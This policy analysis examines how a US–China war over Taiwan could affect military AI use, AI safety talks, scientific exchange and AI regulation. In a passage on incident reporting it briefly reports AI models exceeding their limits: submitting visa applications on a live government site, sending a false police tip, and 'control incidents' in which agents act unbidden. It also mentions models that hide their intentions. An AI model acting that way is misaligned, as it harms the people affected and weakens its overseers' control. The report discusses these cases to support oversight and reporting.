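People who favour early use can point out that decisions would otherwise often fall to an exhausted officer. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them. With a reliable AI assistant, the crew might have noticed the mistake in time. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US government argued in a 2018 paper that automated targeting could make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians.

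Waiting would also get people killed. If a model could find Chinese missile launchers an hour sooner, or help a ship's crew tell real missiles from decoys, a commander who refused to use it would be accepting deaths it might have prevented. China might use its own models whatever the United States decided, and American forces could lose the fight for Taiwan because they had held back a useful tool.

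Laboratory tests cannot fully establish how a model will perform against an enemy who is trying to defeat it, and some of that knowledge comes only from use. Ukraine's forces improved their drones by fighting with them. *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, in The Straits Times, reports that drones now cause an estimated 70 percent of Russian casualties. Michael says that the Ukrainians "invented what they actually needed" because the United States did not have it. An army that waited for proof of reliability could enter the war with worse tools and officers who had never learned when to distrust them.

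These are good reasons to compare a model with the people it would assist instead of demanding perfection. But the comparison requires error rates for both, and an untested model's error rate is unknown. A hundred copies of one model that receive the same misleading image could also all make the same mistake within minutes, whereas a hundred tired officers would make scattered mistakes. Learning from use works best when failures are visible and the damage is limited, as with a drone that misses a truck. It works badly for advice on nuclear escalation, because there may be no chance to correct a mistake.

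The case for early use is strongest in jobs such as planning supplies and repairing friendly networks, where people can often spot and correct mistakes. For targeting, an army could first run the model alongside its existing staff without acting on the model's suggestions. If the model made 1,000 suggestions a day, staff would probably see a fault that affects one suggestion in 1,000 within three days, if they had time to check every suggestion and could recognise the fault.

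## What would happen to US–China safety talks and scientific contact

If an American AI system attacked the wrong Chinese network during a war over Taiwan, Washington would need a way to tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack, and Beijing would need a reason to believe it. In 2026 the two governments agreed to create a channel for such messages. Scientists from both countries have been meeting unofficially for longer, and many researchers from China work in American labs. A war would threaten all of these contacts, some much more than others.

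### What the two countries had by December 2026

In the oldest official commitment, made in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. President Trump and Xi may have widened that commitment in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

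VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). It is also unclear whether human involvement means that one person could approve a whole operation or that a commander would have to confirm every strike, a question raised in Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

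The AI dialogue is more practical. It first met in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), although Biden's officials had discussed AI with Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024. Later in September, the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents and plans for another session by the end of November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, for AI. Bessent expected the next session to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). United Daily News reported that the two sides had set it for 27 November. By 4 December, no public report showed whether it had taken place.

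The incident channel may not be working yet. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements in mid-November did not say who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on which incidents to share, and probably hire or assign technical staff to run the channel. 华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reports that Chinese negotiators wanted the November session to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what to do if a country failed to report one.

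The two militaries are also talking again. In November they held a meeting on crisis communication in Washington and another on maritime safety in Shanghai, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). In September, Admiral Paparo met General Yang Zhibin, whose command covers the Taiwan Strait. Negotiators are working slowly on a memorandum to prevent accidents.

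The best-known unofficial talks on AI safety are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in England in October 2023. Such talks, whose participants cannot commit their governments, are called Track 2. In Beijing in March 2024, participants from both countries proposed red lines for AI, including a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. That year, Chinese and Western researchers published a joint warning in *Science* about extreme AI risks. According to Stanford University's AI Index, American and Chinese researchers wrote more AI papers together between 2010 and 2021 than researchers from any other pair of countries.

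### What Beijing cut off in 2022 and 2024

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Three days after she arrived, China cancelled three sets of military talks, including those on maritime safety and those between regional commanders. It also suspended climate talks and four kinds of cooperation on crime and migration. The climate talks resumed that November after Biden met Xi in Bali, but the military talks did not resume until after the two presidents met again a year later. Between those meetings, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, and China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

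In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms control talks to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. The talks had begun only the previous November.

In both disputes, Beijing cut off the talks meant to prevent an accidental war, even though there was no fighting. Some Chinese officers have compared crisis rules to seat belts, which they say encourage drivers to speed. If Beijing believes that American ships are more cautious when they can't be sure of getting a call through, it has reason to stop talking just when Washington most wants to talk. The maritime safety meetings and the contacts with the command facing Taiwan, which Beijing cancelled in 2022, are active again. In a quarantine of Taiwan, they would probably be among the first contacts Beijing cancels.

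The AI dialogue has some protection because it belongs to the trade negotiations, which Beijing did not suspend in 2022. In November 2026, China held back from retaliating when Washington tightened its chip rules, partly because Xi wants stable relations before a party congress in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. But Taiwan matters more to Beijing than chip rules do. In May, Xi called it "the most important issue in China-U.S. relations", according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In a blockade, each country's trade officials would be imposing sanctions on the other country, and an AI dialogue that depended on those officials would probably stop.

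Presidents can sometimes agree on a principle even when their officials aren't meeting. Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons four months after China suspended the arms-control talks.

### What keeps a channel open

Some channels between hostile states have lasted because they did one narrow job and technical staff ran them. In 1972, the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules for close encounters at sea, and their officers met every year to review violations. They kept meeting after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, when much other contact stopped.

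Cooperation can also continue when each side depends on the other. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the European Space Agency abandoned a joint Mars mission with Russia within months. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, let its agreement with Russia expire in November 2024, which shut out about 500 scientists affiliated with Russian institutes. But American and Russian crews continued to share the International Space Station, because the Russian section kept it in orbit and the American section supplied much of its power.

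Even countries at war can work together through a host they both accept. From July 2022 to July 2023, Russian and Ukrainian inspectors worked with Turkish and UN officials in Istanbul to check ships carrying Ukrainian grain through the Black Sea. About 33 million tonnes reached world markets before Russia withdrew.

The AI incident channel has a narrow purpose, but neither country depends on the other to keep it running. It would be more valuable in a war, when accidents would be more likely and harder to tell from attacks. Israel attacked the American ship Liberty in the eastern Mediterranean during the Six-Day War in 1967, and President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading there were going to help the ship. An AI channel could carry similar messages, but they would be harder to verify. The Soviet Union could watch where the aircraft went. A Chinese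 official would find it much harder to confirm that a piece of software had acted on its own, and an attacker who was caught might make the same claim.

Reporting an accident could also expose intelligence operations. To warn Beijing that a model had got loose in a Chinese network, Washington might have to reveal that it had access to that network and how it got in. Triolo thinks an incident channel could still be useful when tensions are high, depending on how well it protects sensitive information. The two governments could agree in peacetime on a short message format for identifying the affected system and how to stop the damage, without explaining the method of entry. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a "habit of talking", and officials would be more likely to believe a message from someone they had dealt with before.

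The predictions in the table are inferences from these cases.

| Contact | During a quarantine | During a war between the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Calls between the presidents | More valuable, if Xi accepts them | Rare, perhaps through another country |
| Military talks | Beijing probably suspends them | Closed, except perhaps for an emergency line |
| AI dialogue | Postponed | Closed |
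| AI incident channel | Quiet | Most valuable, but least trusted |
| Unofficial meetings of scientists | Fewer Chinese participants | Small and private, in a third country |
| Joint papers | Fewer new projects | Almost none on frontier AI |

### Unofficial meetings during a war

The closest model for contact between US and Chinese AI scientists is the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957 and brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. In 1962, American and Soviet participants proposed sealed, automatic earthquake sensors to help detect secret nuclear tests. Governments did not adopt the idea at the time, but it gave negotiators an option that required fewer foreign inspectors.

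Pugwash contacts even helped carry messages during a war. In 1967, while American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam, two Frenchmen took an American proposal to Hanoi. One was a scientist in the Pugwash network, and the other knew Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader. The attempt failed, but it let American officials explore terms they did not yet want to offer in public.

Chinese scientists stopped attending Pugwash meetings after 1960 and did not return until 1985. Meetings about AI would be vulnerable to the same kind of withdrawal. In 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Beijing can therefore end a dialogue without announcing anything, by keeping its scientists at home. American participants might also stay away, for fear of losing a security clearance or their employer's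 trust.

Party-run events would give Beijing even more control. In November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's international department hosted a political dialogue in Beijing that included think-tanks and universities, according to Anews' *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (2026). The two sides have held this dialogue 15 times, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi used the latest one to call for more exchange on science and AI, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). The party could use the dialogue to send messages in a crisis, but the Chinese participants would be unlikely to admit that a Chinese model had a dangerous fault.

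### What earlier breaks did to science

The First World War split science into two camps, and Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues for years afterwards. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) compares scientists in fields that had relied on the best foreign research with those in fields that had relied on the best research from their own side. After 1914, the first group published fewer papers in top journals, produced less Nobel-nominated work, and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. The decline was twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1 percent of research as for those who had relied on the top 3 percent.

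A similar break in AI would affect the two countries differently. The leading American labs already keep many of their methods secret, so Chinese researchers would lose less than they would have a decade ago. If American labs are as far ahead as they seem, they would lose little by no longer reading Chinese papers. American academics might lose more, because they do much of their alignment research on open models, and many of the best are Chinese. If Beijing stopped the release of new models, academics could keep using the Chinese models they had already downloaded but could not study newer ones.

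Scientists can also stop publishing by choice. In 1939 Leo Szilard tried to persuade other physicists to keep quiet about nuclear fission, but a French team published anyway. In 1940 American physicists set up a committee that held back sensitive papers, and many of their results remained secret until after the war. One of these was Enrico Fermi's finding that very pure graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor without absorbing too many of them. A faulty German measurement suggested that graphite would not work, so the German programme relied on scarce heavy water.

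The secrecy may have slowed Germany, but it alerted the Soviet Union. In 1942, the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that the Americans were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. If the best-known American AI researchers suddenly stopped publishing during a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese analysts might conclude that the United States had a secret AI project, whether or not it did.

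The same AI safety result can help an enemy and prevent an accident. A paper showing that a training method makes models hide their intentions would help Chinese labs build more reliable models, but it could also help them avoid losing control of a model that might harm Americans. Governments have sometimes shared safety measures with rivals in such cases. Soon after the Cuban missile crisis, American officials publicly described coded locks that prevent unauthorised people from arming a nuclear weapon, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would adopt them. The locks made accidents less likely without making the weapons more powerful. Many alignment methods, however, make a model more useful as well as safer, so a wartime government would be more reluctant to share them.

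### Researchers from China in American labs

MacroPolo, an American research group, found that 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. It counted authors at a leading AI conference, so the share at frontier labs may differ. Most such researchers stay. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think-tank, found that of 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions.

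In a war, the legal position of Chinese-born researchers in the United States would depend on their citizenship rather than their birthplace. Only US citizens can normally get a security clearance, so a lab that moved its best models onto classified systems would exclude Chinese citizens from working on them. The June 2026 export controls on two Anthropic models already applied to foreign nationals inside the United States. The government could also stop renewing visas. In a declared war, the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 would let the president detain or deport citizens of the enemy country who had not become US citizens. Congress has not declared war since 1942, so courts would probably have to decide whether the law applied.

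Suspicion would also extend to American citizens. In 2018, the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to several failed prosecutions of academics before it ended in 2022. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), by Yu Xie and colleagues, surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 72 percent did not feel safe as researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, but the survey took place in peacetime. In November 2026, unproven allegations of Chinese spying around Nvidia's chief executive strengthened calls in Washington for tougher measures against China, according to The Straits Times.

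Nationality is a poor way to find spies, even though Chinese authorities could pressure a researcher to spy by threatening relatives in China. Klaus Fuchs, who was born in Germany, gave the Soviet Union secrets from Los Alamos because he was a communist, and so did Theodore Hall, who was born in New York. Labs could instead limit how many people of any nationality can copy a model's weights, and record every attempt to copy them.

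Excluding foreigners has also backfired. In 1940 Britain kept Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, physicists from Austria and Germany, out of its secret radar work. They studied fission instead and worked out that a small amount of uranium could make a bomb, which led to the British atomic programme. In June 1950, shortly before the Korean War began, the United States revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. It held him under partial house arrest for five years, then let him leave for China, where he led its missile programme. If American labs pushed out hundreds of AI researchers during a war over Taiwan, their capabilities and alignment work would both slow, and some of those researchers would take their knowledge to Chinese labs.

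### Whether a war could lead to an agreement on AI

The best precedent for a dangerous crisis leading to agreement is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. During the crisis, the American government took about 12 hours to receive and decode one of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's most important messages. In June 1963 the two countries agreed to set up a direct teletype line, and in August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. The crisis made both leaders more willing to sign, but their governments had been negotiating about tests since 1958 and the technical work was already largely done. The crisis also ended without a war, whereas after a war over Taiwan leaders would be angrier and might have no draft treaty on AI to return to.

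The test ban left out underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to check them. Kennedy wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, while Khrushchev offered no more than three. They banned only the tests that each country could detect from outside the other's territory.

A limit on training powerful AI would be harder to check from outside, because satellite images can show a large data centre but not what its chips are calculating. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggests that AI chips could occasionally save a copy of part of the model they were working on. Inspectors would compare these copies with the developer's records of its training runs. They would also have to track chips from the factory so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

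A made-up example shows how much inspections depend on tracking chips. Suppose a country declares 4 million chips and uses 100,000 of them for a forbidden training run. If inspectors checked the saved copies from 120 randomly chosen chips, they would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one chip from the run. But if the country had not declared those 100,000 chips, inspectors could check every declared chip and still not find them.

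Nobody currently knows China's chip count that precisely. Epoch AI's lowest and highest estimates of the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for 13 clusters the size of xAI's Colossus when it opened in 2024. A war would increase the uncertainty, because chips would be captured, damaged or hidden. It would also make governments unwilling to list their data centres, since the other side could use the list to choose targets.

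The two countries have tried something similar before. The Korean armistice of 1953, which the Chinese commander signed, banned both sides from bringing in extra weapons. Officers from Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia were to inspect five ports of entry on each side. Each side soon accused the other of cheating. The American-led command ended the inspections in the South in 1956 and abandoned the limit on new weapons a year later. The ceasefire has mostly lasted, partly because each army can see whether the other is crossing the line between them.

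The grain inspections in Istanbul worked for a year because Russia and Ukraine both benefited and inspectors could search ships in a neutral port without seeing anything secret. Inspectors at a data centre that also ran targeting software would see a great deal of secret information. A neutral country might host a few sealed machines that could confirm a lab's records without revealing the model, but engineers would have to design them before the war and convince both the United States and China that nobody had tampered with them.

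Even in peacetime, cooperating with China on AI safety may conflict with Washington's aim of denying it an advantage in AI. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* supports an American-led safety framework that includes China, partly as a way to communicate in a crisis. It warns that if the United States treats AI only as an advantage to deny to China, Beijing will see every safety standard as a possible means of exclusion. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most that current relations allow.

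Enemies could therefore agree most easily on things they can check without inspectors, or would want to do anyway. They might promise not to attack each other's nuclear command networks, since both would be in danger if an attack went wrong. They might also agree to stop building giant data centres, since satellites could monitor construction. A promise to keep humans in charge of weapons would be almost impossible to check, because an army could remove the human approval step with a software update. A limit on frontier training would require inspections, which would probably have to wait until both governments trusted the peace enough to reveal where their remaining chips were.

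## What would happen to AI regulation and safety advocacy at home

Domestic AI laws don't need an enemy's consent, so they could in principle outlast the talks with Beijing. But wartime governments have unusual powers to set laws aside, and AI safety advocates would have to argue for caution while soldiers were dying.

### The rules a war would meet

Binding American rules on frontier AI come mainly from the states. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a wave of state laws on transparency and incident reporting, and Illinois's law also covers safety audits. The table compares these laws with the voluntary federal accord and the European Union's AI Act.

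| Rules | Main duties for frontier labs | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | State attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | State attorney general, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations |
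| Illinois's law | Safety audits | State authorities |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | Test the most powerful general-purpose models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | European Commission, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover |

### What could override the state laws

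A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. Declaring a national emergency unlocks particular powers that Congress has written into other laws, but it doesn't suspend state law in general. President Trump's December 2025 order therefore directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would displace conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute.

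The Defense Production Act could be more effective at overriding state laws. In March 2026, as the Iran war pushed up fuel prices, the Justice Department published an opinion on Sable, an oil company whose Californian pipeline lacked state approval. It concluded that an order under the Act would override the state laws blocking the pipeline, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gas prices soaring, Trump administration sets stage to OK controversial offshore oil* (2026). The department reasoned that such an order has the force of federal law, and that the Act protects a company from penalties for obeying the order. It also thought courts probably couldn't review the finding that the order was necessary, as Mondaq's *New DOJ OLC Opinion Authorizes Broad Use Of The Defense Production Act* explains.

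The administration then used the Act to restart the pipeline. In August a federal judge ruled that California could not use its environmental rules to shut the pipeline down again, as Bilyk reported in *CA can't 'veto' Trump's decision to order Santa Barbara oil pipeline restart* (2026). According to Law360's *Feds Gain Ground In Energy Permit Turf War With States*, the ruling will probably embolden the federal government but not settle the question.

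In a war over Taiwan, the Pentagon could order a lab to deliver a new model within days and exempt the lab from first publishing the safety report California requires. The legal argument for the exemption would be weaker than it was for the oil pipeline. The Justice Department relied partly on a clause about maximizing domestic energy supplies, and the Act has no similar clause for AI. The pipeline also couldn't run without permits, whereas a lab can usually deliver a model and still file a report. An order about one model wouldn't change the lab's duties for its other models.

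The government might not need an order. California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract, and it lets labs remove information from their published documents to protect national security. A secrecy clause in a Pentagon contract could therefore stop a lab from reporting a serious incident to the state. Classification would have a similar effect, because an engineer who sent classified details to a state official who lacked clearance would be committing a crime.

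The president could not order a state attorney general to stop enforcing the law. After November's elections, Democrats will hold 30 governorships (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Courts also still limit what a president can do to a state. A divided appeals court panel upheld a block on Trump's use of California's National Guard in Los Angeles (Law360, *9th Circ. Blocks Trump's Calif. National Guard Deployment*). That case concerned a domestic deployment, and judges might defer more to a president fighting China.

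### What a Democratic Congress could do

Congress could override every state AI law at once, but it has shown little interest in doing so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on such laws from a budget bill. The main proposal now is the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. The original version would have barred states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

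Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate. From January they can investigate, withhold funding and refuse to pass laws. But they are four votes short of the 60 needed to end a Senate filibuster, and well short of the two-thirds in each chamber required to override a veto. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026) therefore predicts friction with the White House rather than sweeping new laws. The new majority could more easily protect the state laws than pass a strict federal one.

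War could change how members of Congress vote. In October 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks, a Senate controlled by Democrats voted 98 to 1 for the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance. Many of the new powers were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress renewed most of them. The government secretly used one of these powers to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The public found out in 2013, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

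An emergency AI law could follow the same course. An expiry date would make Congress vote on whether to renew it, but members can't properly judge the law's powers without knowing how officials use them. A bipartisan group of more than two dozen House members has formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to look into AI malfunctions and advise Congress on how to respond. In a war, its usefulness would depend on whether the executive branch let its members learn about classified incidents.

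### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House accord imposes no legal duties, so a lab could drop its commitments without anyone suspending a law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The FTC can punish companies that deceive customers about their practices, but it would probably not pursue a lab for putting war work ahead of an audit.

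The accord's safeguards are also barely in place. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to aim for an independent board committee's first compliance review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If a blockade began that winter, labs would have no established routine of audits and reviews to defend.

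War could make it easier for the companies to keep the promise they made in the accord to meet regularly and set safety standards. Such meetings could expose them to antitrust claims, and plaintiffs have already sued over an alleged agreement to "pace" AI. The Defense Production Act's section on voluntary agreements gives companies a defence against such claims if the government approves and supervises their cooperation. Officials could use this section to let labs tell one another about dangerous faults as well as to share chips.

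Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October and appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, and its report is due within 120 days, by mid-February 2027 (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It will consider whether to require labs to notify the government of security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards. It will also examine civil liberties and the possible harm from too much regulation, according to the Hindustan Times.

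Two incidents at Anthropic have strengthened the case for mandatory reporting. During tests between May and August, Anthropic's models submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. In July, another of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, which Anthropic did not detect until late September. Clayton said a lab is responsible if its product hacks a website, and that Americans "want to know the government is the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk (2026)).

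*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes new federal guidance that distinguishes ordinary hacking from a "control incident", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and breaches its operator's limits. The guidance also asks labs to share near-misses so that investigators can see which faults recur.

Incident reporting is probably the safety rule most likely to survive a war. If something strange happened in an American power company's network, officials would urgently need to know whether the cause was China or a lab's runaway model. They might not need a new law to require reports, because the Defense Production Act lets the president gather information from companies. President Biden used that power in 2023 to make labs report their safety tests, though Trump revoked the order in 2025. Wartime reports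 would probably be secret, so other labs and outside researchers might not learn from them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is designing the reporting process and would also have to help equip the military for the war.

### The European exemption

No American president can suspend the EU's AI Act. The Act exempts AI systems that are supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a soldier or a private contractor operates them. A system that a lab built only for European armies would be exempt, but if the lab also sold it to hospitals, the Act would apply to that use. The Act would also apply if the police borrowed a military system for ordinary law enforcement.

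European governments could still stretch the exemption by describing more of their work as national security, which the EU's treaties leave to its member states. For exceptional reasons of public security, national authorities can also temporarily allow some high-risk systems to be used before the usual checks are complete. The European Commission might hesitate to fine an American lab while Europe depended on American weapons and intelligence.

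Washington could also keep a model out of Europe. Its export controls on two Anthropic models lasted from 12 to 30 June 2026 (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*), and European users lost access along with everyone else. If models stayed on sale in Europe and the EU stayed out of the fighting, EU rules could become the main source of outside scrutiny of American labs, though they would reveal little about a model that only the Pentagon used.

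### How a call to slow down would sound in wartime

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, from July 2026, and Amodei's essay that September argued for a slower pace of frontier AI development. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside labs, coordinating the pace of progress between companies, and cooperating internationally. During a war with China, officials might see the evaluators as a security risk and an agreement between labs to slow down as sabotage, and they could call cooperation with Beijing treason. Amodei's insistence on staying ahead of China would give him some protection against the charge of helping the enemy, but advocates who want both countries to stop at once would find that charge harder to answer.

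Milder forms of that charge are common in peacetime. In May 2026 Trump postponed an order on voluntary model reviews, saying he did not want a "blocker" in the way of the American lead over China. David Sacks had reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted" (Lennett 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump signed a very similar order less than two weeks later, so the accusation only delayed the policy. In a war, safety advocates might do best by appealing to the army's need for reliable models.

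The United States has imprisoned people for wartime speech. The Espionage Act of 1917 made it a crime to obstruct recruitment or encourage disloyalty in the armed forces, and a 1918 amendment outlawed abusive language about the government or the flag. Prosecutors brought about 2,000 cases under the two laws and won roughly half. The socialist leader Eugene Debs received a ten-year sentence for a speech that praised people convicted of resisting the draft, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld his conviction.

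Courts protect speech much better now. Since 1969 the government has been able to punish a call to break the law only if the speaker intends to provoke immediate lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. A campaigner who demanded an AI pause during a war would almost certainly be within her rights. But the parts of the Espionage Act that protect defence secrets are still in force, and courts have not excused leaks on the ground that they served the public interest. An employee who gave the campaigner classified test results could go to prison. If the government classified more AI work, she would have less evidence she could safely use.

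### Employees, money and public opinion

California's law protects certain lab employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities. Staff working on classified projects would have to take their concerns to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee, which might keep those concerns secret. Employees could also refuse to do military work. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. A similar petition would be much harder to organise while China was attacking American ships.

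The government can also hurt its critics without prosecuting them. Anthropic won its free-speech case in California, but the final ruling came six months after the government began punishing it. A small advocacy group without Anthropic's billions of dollars in revenue might have to close before such a ruling came.

A wartime recession would also cut the donations that many safety groups depend on. Groups with Chinese contacts or foreign donors could face investigations. In November the Justice Department created a task force to stop foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters from compromising American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Safety groups are not among its stated targets, but in a war officials might suspect that Beijing was behind a campaign to slow American labs.

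More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll in November said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Some may have been thinking of electricity bills and jobs, so the poll doesn't show how many would support slower development during a war. In the days after the September 11 attacks, 55 percent of Americans in one poll thought people would have to give up some civil liberties to fight terrorism. Ten years later, 40 percent thought so. Advocates for AI safety could therefore have the least support in the first weeks of a war, when officials would be writing the emergency rules. A serious accident with a military model might restore public support for them, or officials might blame the accident on China.

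### What the atomic scientists won

Scientists who objected to using the atomic bomb had almost no influence until the Second World War ended. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition urging President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first publishing surrender terms and giving Japan a chance to accept them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had the petition classified, and Truman probably did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

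The scientists were far more effective after the war. In October 1945, the War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers run atomic energy and imposed harsh penalties for breaches of secrecy. Scientists from the project's laboratories formed a federation, gave talks around the country and lobbied members of Congress. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill, which became the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946 and gave control to a commission of five civilians.

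Civilian control under the Act was still strict. The Act gave the government ownership of nearly all fissile material and the plants that produced it. It treated information about atomic weapons as secret from the moment anyone created it, and allowed the death penalty for passing it on with intent to harm the United States. It also cut Britain off from this information, although Britain had helped to build the bomb. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had strengthened support for secrecy while Congress was debating the bill.

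AI researchers might get a similar opportunity after a war over Taiwan, if they had plans ready and the public trusted them. The atomic scientists had authority because they had helped win World War II, but critics might accuse AI safety advocates of having tried to slow down a weapon their country needed.

### How China's rules might change

Chinese AI rules are stricter than American ones about what models tell the public. The 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values". Under a technical standard, companies are to collect at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and check that it refuses at least 95 percent of them. In a war, officials could add questions about casualties, food shortages or unrest and demand new tests within days. They might also increase the penalties for fake war videos.

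Those rules don't apply to AI that Chinese organisations develop without offering it to the public, so the army's models could be entirely exempt. A national framework revised in 2025 lists loss of human control among AI's dangers, but it is only guidance. The Communist Party has its own reasons to fear a system it can't control, and could quickly turn that guidance into orders.

Censorship could make those orders less effective. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new illness, which turned out to be Covid-19. An engineer who found a dangerous fault in a Chinese military model might keep quiet for fear of a similar reprimand. Chinese scientists can advise officials privately, but they could hardly organise a public campaign like the one American scientists ran in 1945.

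### Less regulation or more

A war would probably weaken some AI rules and tighten others. In early 1942, the Roosevelt administration took more control over what companies made, halting civilian car production, but it also relaxed antitrust enforcement by agreeing to postpone cases that might interfere with war production.

The US government showed the same pattern with AI in 2026, when officials were reluctant to regulate how labs develop AI but willing to control who could use it. A June order ruled out compulsory licensing, but ten days later the government imposed its export controls on Anthropic. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

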